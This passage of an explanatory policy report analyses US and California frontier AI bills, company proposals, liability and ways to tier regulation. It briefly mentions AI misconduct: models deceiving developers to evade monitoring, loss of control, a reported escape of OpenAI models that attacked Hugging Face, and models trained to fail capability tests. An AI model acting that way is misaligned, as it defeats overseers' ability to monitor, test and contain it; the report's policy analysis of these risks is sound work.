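That federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below.

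| Tier | Which developers | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department and disclose major owners; report every three months on risks from internal use |
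| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

Revenue and spending are totals for the company and its affiliates over the previous three years, so the revenue test for a large developer is much lower than California's. A company with steady revenue would meet it at about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of the $500 million in SB 53. The spending test is therefore the main one that excludes smaller developers.

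Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Most of these count even if nobody is hurt. Breaking any tier's duties can bring fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, but a large developer that only fails to register pays $10,000 a day.

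Developers in the base tier have to disclose little about safety. Their report on a new model must include any risk assessments they carried out under their framework, but they aren't required to have a framework. They also have to publish the report only if they make the model available to others, so a company that keeps its model for its own use would only have to report incidents.

### Rich laboratories with no revenue

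The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Representative Trahan's office, the draft defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million. It required only these developers to have a framework and a licensed evaluator.

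Revenue is a poor proxy for how dangerous a research laboratory is, because investors can give a new company billions of dollars to train a powerful model years before it has anything to sell. Under the June draft, such a company would have had only the basic duties, however much computing power it bought.

The July bill only partly fixes this, because a developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants Congress to put a developer in the top tier if it passes either test. The table compares the three approaches for four imaginary companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

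| Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | June draft | July bill | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | Basic duties | Frontier | Very large |
| $60 million | $12 billion | Basic duties | Large | Very large |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | Large | Large | Large |
| $30 billion, mostly from other business | $500 million | Large | Frontier | Very large |

The new text covers the second company, which has a little revenue, but still not the first. It also relaxes the draft's rules for the third company, which would no longer need a licensed evaluator, and the fourth, which would no longer need a framework.

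King's change would bring in the first company, but it would also put the fourth in the top tier because of revenue that may have nothing to do with AI. A test based on spending alone would avoid both problems by placing the first two companies in the top tier and leaving the fourth in the lowest. But spending is harder to verify than revenue, because companies have some freedom to decide which costs to attribute to AI.

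### Auditors and licensed evaluators

Both upper tiers require outside checks. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A very large developer's evaluator also judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. King compares the auditor's job to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the evaluator's to judging whether the essay's arguments are sound.

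A weak framework could therefore pass an audit. To limit this risk, the bill requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum standards for frameworks within 180 days.

The Under Secretary would also license the evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. An applicant has to explain how it will test a company's safeguards and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A licensed organisation can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected. It keeps the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

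Each very large developer would choose its evaluator and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator would have to report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it will address any weaknesses, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether that is enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have to report this within seven days.

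A company could redact the public version of these reports for reasons such as trade secrets, but the government could read everything.

King expects competition to produce good evaluators, since developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones and the government can revoke the licences of bad ones. However, developers might avoid strict ones too, and an evaluator that depends on a few very large clients could face the same kind of pressure as the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. The bill forbids conflicts of interest and requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether evaluators are independent.

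The threat of lawsuits would do little to make evaluators careful. If an evaluator approves a model that later causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury, and only if they can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator and few organisations would accept that risk. But this protection leaves the risk of losing their licence as evaluators' main reason to be careful.

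The top tier would also take effect late. The licensing rules could take 180 days, and very large developers would then have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. The total is about 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Evaluators would judge whether a company's safeguards reduce risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when it has been mitigated enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both.

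This is a looser test than asking whether each safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $20 billion a year, so it passes, as it would at any probability below 5 percent. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, a hundred times its cost, but the model passes without it.

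The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a heart valve, but the same patient takes the risk and gets the benefit. With a frontier model, the company and its customers get most of the benefits, while a catastrophe could kill people who have never used it. The benchmark could allow a more profitable model to pose more danger to other people.

The benchmark also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and companies would prefer the favorable one. The Under Secretary could reduce such disagreements by setting minimum standards for assessments. Regulators could also require safeguards that are clearly worth their cost, whether or not the model would pass without them, but the bill's definition gives them little reason to.

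### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and can raise but not lower them by regulation.

Raising a threshold can free ordinary developers from the rules, but it doesn't account for algorithms becoming more efficient. If they become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The first developers to reach a dangerous ability might still be above the threshold, but later developers could reach the same ability with far less compute than the threshold.

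The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient algorithms. Doing so could require a lower threshold, which the same section doesn't allow. King wants Congress to let the Under Secretary move the compute threshold in either direction. The bill also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to move individual models into the upper tier.

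### Emergency orders

The bill's most powerful preemptive measure, which applies to all three tiers, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the government must show that it has adequate evidence.

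To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The government could therefore stop a model for about four and a half months before it had to renew the order.

Developers can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, so a mistaken order could delay a company by 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

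Orders normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company can't release a close copy under another name. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order can go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also makes these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

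The Secretary of Commerce never has to act, whatever the evidence, whereas bank regulators must act under prompt corrective action. The only automatic step is that a licensed evaluator must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours, and only very large developers have licensed evaluators. Halting a leading company's best model would be at least as unpopular as closing a bank, so the Secretary might be tempted to delay, as thrift regulators were.

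### Supporters and critics

King's main argument for the bill is that it doesn't write today's technical standards into law. Evaluators can update their methods as models change, and Congress can later revise the thresholds without rebuilding the system. Companies below the frontier would have no duties under the bill. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

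The June draft was less well received. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it "meaningfully better".

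The FRONTIER Act's current text would require developers to report a model's escape but sets no specific standard for preventing one. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to add containment rules after OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The sponsors also dropped two useful parts of the June draft. One protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations. The other authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would have licensed the evaluators. The July bill assigns the licensing to a new office without authorising a budget for it.

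### The override of state law

The most sharply disputed provision of the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

The July bill's override is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

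It is not entirely clear how the bill would affect existing state laws. It refers to "new substantive obligations", which could mean only obligations created after it passes. But it also stops states from enforcing such laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Representative Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. Congress could prevent years of litigation by specifying whether the clause covers existing laws.

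Supporters argue that a national standard would spare companies duplicate reports and conflicting instructions. Companies already face some duplication, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But removing it would leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years needs a framework under SB 53 but would not need one under the federal bill.

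Congress could avoid this by making the federal rules a minimum and letting states add to them. That would leave companies with several sets of rules, but it would protect the public if the federal office were slow or short of money.

The FRONTIER Act's override of state law would probably leave more room for lawsuits than the one for medical devices, because the act preserves general laws, which should include ordinary negligence law. A developer could then comply with every federal duty and still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused.

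The House has referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Subramanyam had hoped for a committee session on it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. By early December, Congress had still passed no federal framework for frontier AI. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

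### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced bills that go well beyond SB 53. One, AB 1, would tighten SB 53 by lowering its compute threshold to 10^25 operations and placing evaluators inside companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Another, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

SB 27 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. From April 2027, it would cap the share of their computing power they could use for that research, which includes training models, running experiments and operating AI agents. They would also have to wait a set period after finishing a model before using it to automate their research, although they could sell it to customers immediately. The bill leaves both the cap and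 the length of the wait blank. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar waiting period.

Companies would publish monthly reports on their models and how they divide their computing power. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of computing power for safety work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year for safety research and for national or international agreements. Their first major concern is that the bill's waiting period and cap don't cover models trained with less than 10^25 operations.

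Such models can be substantial. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations,

just under the threshold. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a newly trained model of this kind to beat the larger but older models that a wait of several months would allow. A company could then automate its research with the smaller model and lose very little time.

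The cap might have the same weakness. Suppose it is 50 percent, and a company uses 70 percent of its computing power for research. The company should have to cut that share by 20 percentage points. But if work with smaller models doesn't count, it could move 30 points' worth of experiments to them and report only 40 percent, without reducing its research. A company that moved enough spending to smaller models could even fall below the $1 billion threshold, so the cap would no longer apply to it.

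These tricks would be hard to catch at first. Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Developers could also choose how to measure their computing power. Lifland and colleagues fear the bill may come too late in any case, because they expect AI to outperform human AI researchers during 2027.

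They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. This need not burden small companies, because SB 27 could still apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion on AI research, as long as it counted spending on models of every size. The bill would then limit the largest companies' research budgets directly, and they could no longer avoid it by using a more efficient algorithm.

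## Proposals to let governments block an AI model, and the case for acting after harm

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one of several proposals for stopping a dangerous AI model. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested ways for a government agency to block models, while OpenAI wanted the government to test models but let developers decide whether to release them. Others doubt that officials know enough about AI to approve or refuse a model. They would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause and help society withstand it.

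### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) wrote its *Advanced AI Framework* mainly for the US federal government. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory that spends that much but has no revenue would therefore have the full set of duties, which it would escape under the FRONTIER Act. A large company with a small AI project would not be covered, because only AI revenue counts.

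Developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report whenever they release a significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident.

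Each developer would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with any of the company's risk estimates. Because companies might look for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in the most important cases.

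Anthropic is less definite about how to stop an unsafe model and offers lawmakers several options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports and evaluations, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

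A finding of catastrophic risk is the only ground for blocking a model that requires anyone to measure its danger. If a company shut out its evaluator, the agency could block the company's next release without proving anything about the model.

The framework also lists ways to limit officials' discretion. The agency could act only on the listed findings, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It might have to ask a court for every remedy, though in an emergency it could impose temporary measures that would lapse if the court did not uphold them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a quick court review.

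These limits would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But they could also stop the agency from acting on a danger that the evaluator had missed. For example, if intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group had found a way around a model's safeguards, the agency would have no grounds to act unless the developer or its evaluator changed its assessment.

### How close this comes to aviation rules

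In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Amodei wants an equivalent of the FAA, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Amodei argues that the evidence of danger became much stronger when Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks.

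Anthropic's framework is weaker than aircraft certification in one important way. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design, so if the evidence is inadequate, the plane stays on the ground. Under the framework, a company can release a model unless the agency has established one of the listed violations. The framework also doesn't require an evaluator to finish its review before each release, so if a company released a model just after its evaluator had reviewed a risk report, the public could use it for months before the next review.

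Approval in advance does not guarantee safety, as the certification of the 737 MAX showed. An AI evaluator would depend on the developer for information, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

### Waiting periods and Anthropic's training delay

By September, Amodei thought testing was no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

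Under these principles, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators working inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees, would check whether its safeguards worked as described. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

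Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Companies have used AI for years to write code and filter data, so a ban on all such help would be impractical. Amodei is concerned about the other extreme, in which models build their successors without people understanding or taking part in the work.

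Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the arrival of AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The delays are modest partly because companies could keep doing research with their older models while they waited.

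Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model. The delay is six weeks, but Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic continued its other research. The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. If it kept the waiting period as AI research became automated, the postponement would grow, reaching about two weeks once research was fully automated.

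Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, instead proposes pausing research as soon as possible, trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resuming only if the talks fail. It argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

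### Tests without a power to block

The Trump administration chose a voluntary review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

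Under the executive order, a developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any authority to create licences or other permission requirements for AI models, so a company with a troubling model can decline to take part.

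OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before public release. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI preferred this civilian body to the National Security Agency, which the White House had put in charge of evaluating risks.

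The Center would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. These requirements could still put considerable pressure on a company, since customers and investors would notice if it ignored a serious warning. Federal agencies would also refuse to use frontier models without a recognised evaluation.

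The blueprint would set a deadline for each test. If the Center missed it, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the Center can finish four evaluations in that time. If companies submit six models at once, two can be released untested. The staff could test all six, but less thoroughly. A company worried about its results would also have a reason to submit its model when the Center was busiest.

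In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the Institute for Security and Technology's blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that the plan's central weakness is that the requirement means least when the Center is most overloaded. Computing costs would probably not be the main constraint, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training it. The Center would have more trouble hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them much more.

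Without a deadline, a slow agency could hold up harmless models indefinitely. Khan suggests a limited extension when the Center runs late, instead of automatic permission. In the example, the two extra models would wait another few weeks and then get a proper test. Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to build a network of private assessors for other reviews. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government might do this work itself sooner and more independently.

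### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

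The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue such an order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

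This was much narrower than Anthropic's June framework, under which the government could have grounds to act if an evaluator found catastrophic risk, a report was missing, or the company shut an evaluator out. Under the draft, the department would have to prove the danger itself. That could be very hard, because its only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator chosen by the developer.

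The draft would also place fewer checks on evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license them, while the draft would let them certify themselves and give the department no power to set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research.

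In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to a power as substantial as blocking a model, but not one so high that the government could never use that power.

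Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Officials can already pressure companies informally, and he cites the treatment of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a damaging example. He thinks a formal order that the company could quickly challenge in court would be better for everyone.

Anthropic's fear of political abuse is reasonable, but the draft guarded against it mainly by making every block difficult. The June framework had better protections, such as equal treatment of similar models and temporary orders that expire unless a court approves them. In November, Amodei also moved away from the draft's position on state law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

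### The case for acting after harm

People who oppose requiring government approval for AI models often argue first that regulators can't know enough to make the decision. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and no official can gather it all. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would have to predict what those people would do with it. Amodei accepts that this is a real problem and that rules written too early can be burdensome and ineffective.

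Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned to use them. A model's abilities can improve quickly while businesses and public services adopt it slowly, so people would usually have time to notice and correct problems.

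They also argue that a model's safety depends heavily on how people use it. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model often lacks the information to determine whether it is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. An email provider that can see who sent the message, and to how many people, is better placed to stop the fraud. Testing the model before release would reveal little about this danger.

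Narayanan and Kapoor are especially wary of policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. As training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive controls to enforce such policies. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also cause failures everywhere at once.

Requiring approval could also protect established companies from competition, because smaller rivals are less able to afford the fixed cost of tests and reports. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this term for Amodei's November plan.

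Under a liability system, a company can release a model without asking the government for permission. It decides when the model is ready, using knowledge that no agency has, and pays damages if its carelessness hurts someone. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale AI Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that developers already face considerable exposure to liability under American law, especially if they neglect the industry's best safety practices, though much about how courts would rule remains uncertain.

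Many who favour a reactive approach also want to make society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage whoever causes them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a better answer to catastrophic risk than restricting models.

### Whether liability can deter a catastrophe

Shavell's judgment-proof problem usually concerns small firms, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt any AI company. Suppose a model has a 1-in-200 yearly chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and its developer has assets of $200 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion of that, so it would skip many safeguards whose benefits to society exceed their cost.

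Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk the developer took, so the developer would pay for catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Weil also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability for some AI harms.

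In the example, the developer escapes liability for $9 billion of expected harm each year. If the same weakness causes one $100 million accident every ten years, courts would have to add $90 billion to the damages for each accident, or 900 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards should be much more than nine times the compensation. The awards would stay within that ratio only if there were about ten such accidents a year. Weil's approach is therefore most promising where small accidents that serve as warnings are common, but some catastrophes might come without warning.

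A catastrophe could also leave victims whom no payment could compensate. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, which relies on liability for severe harm and on publishing test results, neither of which can undo a disastrous release. Khan adds that the blueprint rejects blanket protection from lawsuits but does not specify what standard of care a developer must meet or who could sue.

Liability should work much better for harms that a developer can afford to compensate, such as faulty financial advice or a break-in to another company's computers. Amodei wants to keep liability for this reason and would not let compliance with safety rules protect a company from lawsuits. But in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he rejects the view that liability alone is enough. The largest risks support his position, because the damages could exceed what a developer can pay.

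### Whether evaluators can detect the danger

The power to block a model is useful only if someone can recognise a dangerous one. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report raised doubts about whether the company's own methods could do so. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, two of the main risks that both companies want the government to evaluate.

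If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 out of 500 models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. A regulator that relied on the test would block 8 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so about six in seven of the blocked models would be safe.

If each mistaken block costs $1 billion, the 49 mistakes cost $49 billion. Blocking could still be worthwhile if each dangerous model would have done more than about $6.1 billion of expected harm. An engineered pandemic could easily do that much damage, but preventing a $1 billion cyberattack would not justify such an inaccurate test. If companies could get mistaken blocks lifted quickly, so that each cost only $100 million, the break-even point would fall to about $610 million. Temporary orders with fast appeals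 therefore make more sense than long bans when tests are unreliable.

Regulators' lack of knowledge is a strong objection to letting them block models over ordinary harms. The objection is weaker for a few catastrophic harms, where even a small chance of prevention is very valuable. Lifland expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, but would still give the government the power to block models, because companies would otherwise weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

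### Resilience and regulatory capture

Anthropic's framework has a second part on resilience, so the company apparently does not see resilience as an alternative to controls on developers. It recommends stockpiling reusable respirators, monitoring for unknown diseases, and helping water and power companies fix their software faster. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks and against foreign models that an American agency could never block. Some of the measures are preemptive rules for other industries. One would require firms that make DNA to order to check whether a customer was asking for part of a dangerous virus. California's legislature passed a bill to require this, AB 1864, and Lehane (2026) endorsed it for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

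Resilience reduces the harm a model could cause, and therefore the value of blocking it. If better detection and protective equipment halved the deaths from a pandemic, preventing it would be worth half as much, though that could still be an enormous amount. Anthropic warns that many resilience measures take years to build, and that much less is known about how to prepare for a loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most persuasive if dangerous uses spread slowly enough for defences to keep up.

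Sacks's charge has some basis, because Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to write rules for their own industry. But Anthropic's thresholds would exempt start-ups until they earned or spent very large sums, and Anthropic's own costs would probably rise. Khan sees a problem when a start-up reaches the frontier and suddenly has to pay for audits and tests, much as banks face higher costs when they grow past an asset threshold. Anthropic suggests pooled funding for evaluators, which could ease the problem if contributions rose with revenue.

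The leaked bill points to a different kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules that apply to itself. Khan also worries about companies' influence over the tests, because OpenAI wants the Center to develop them with the companies it will test. Whoever shapes the tests helps decide which models count as dangerous, and later governments may find that influence harder to notice and reverse than a favourable clause in a law. Khan favours publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

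### Collecting evidence first

Governments can take a middle course between requiring approval and waiting for harm by making companies produce evidence now and deciding on stronger powers later. Amodei says Anthropic took this position in 2023 and 2024, when it expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws such as SB 53, hoping the reports they required would help lawmakers write more precise rules later.

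This position appeals to people who disagree about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, because they want governments to reduce uncertainty before committing to drastic measures. Khan thinks Congress could set up disclosure faster than any other part of OpenAI's plan, since companies and states already have templates for it. But Congress should not override state laws until the federal replacement is working, or there could be years with neither in force.

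Evidence helps only if it arrives in time and someone acts on it. Amodei now thinks the evidence justifies letting governments block a model, while Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would require much stronger proof that ordinary defences are not enough. If the first clear sign of a danger is a catastrophe, transparency will have come too late. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions, before anyone knows which company will be affected. In September, Lehane called for shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop, but did not propose letting a government agency enforce them by blocking a model.

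## What AI tiers can be tied to: compute, capability, company size or use

Lawmakers have to decide whose models to examine, as well as which findings should trigger which restrictions. The laws and proposals so far rely on four measures: training compute, what a model can do, how large its developer is, and what people use it for. An ideal measure would track risk closely, be available early, be easy to check and be hard to game, but none of the four does all of this.

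| Measure | How well it tracks risk | When regulators can know it | Cost of checking | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Before training | Low | Copy a larger model, or spend more compute on each answer |
| Capability | Most closely | During or after training | High | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail them |
| Company size | Indirectly | Before training | Low for revenue, higher for AI spending | Split the company, or relabel its spending |
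| Use | Closely for harms tied to a setting, poorly for others | When the product goes on sale, or later | Low for declared use, high for actual use | Sell the product as a general assistant |

### Why regulators start with compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the developer can therefore put strong security in place before there is a model to steal.

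A company that rents out computers can check a developer's compute figure from its own records, without seeing the model or the data. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take at least 53,000 of these chips running for a week, so a developer that rented 10,000 of them for two weeks can't have crossed it.

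The link between compute and danger is weaker. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings new abilities, and new abilities usually allow more harm. Heim and Koessler consider each of these steps imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Like tonnage under REACH, compute measures quantity rather than harmfulness.

### What weakens a compute threshold

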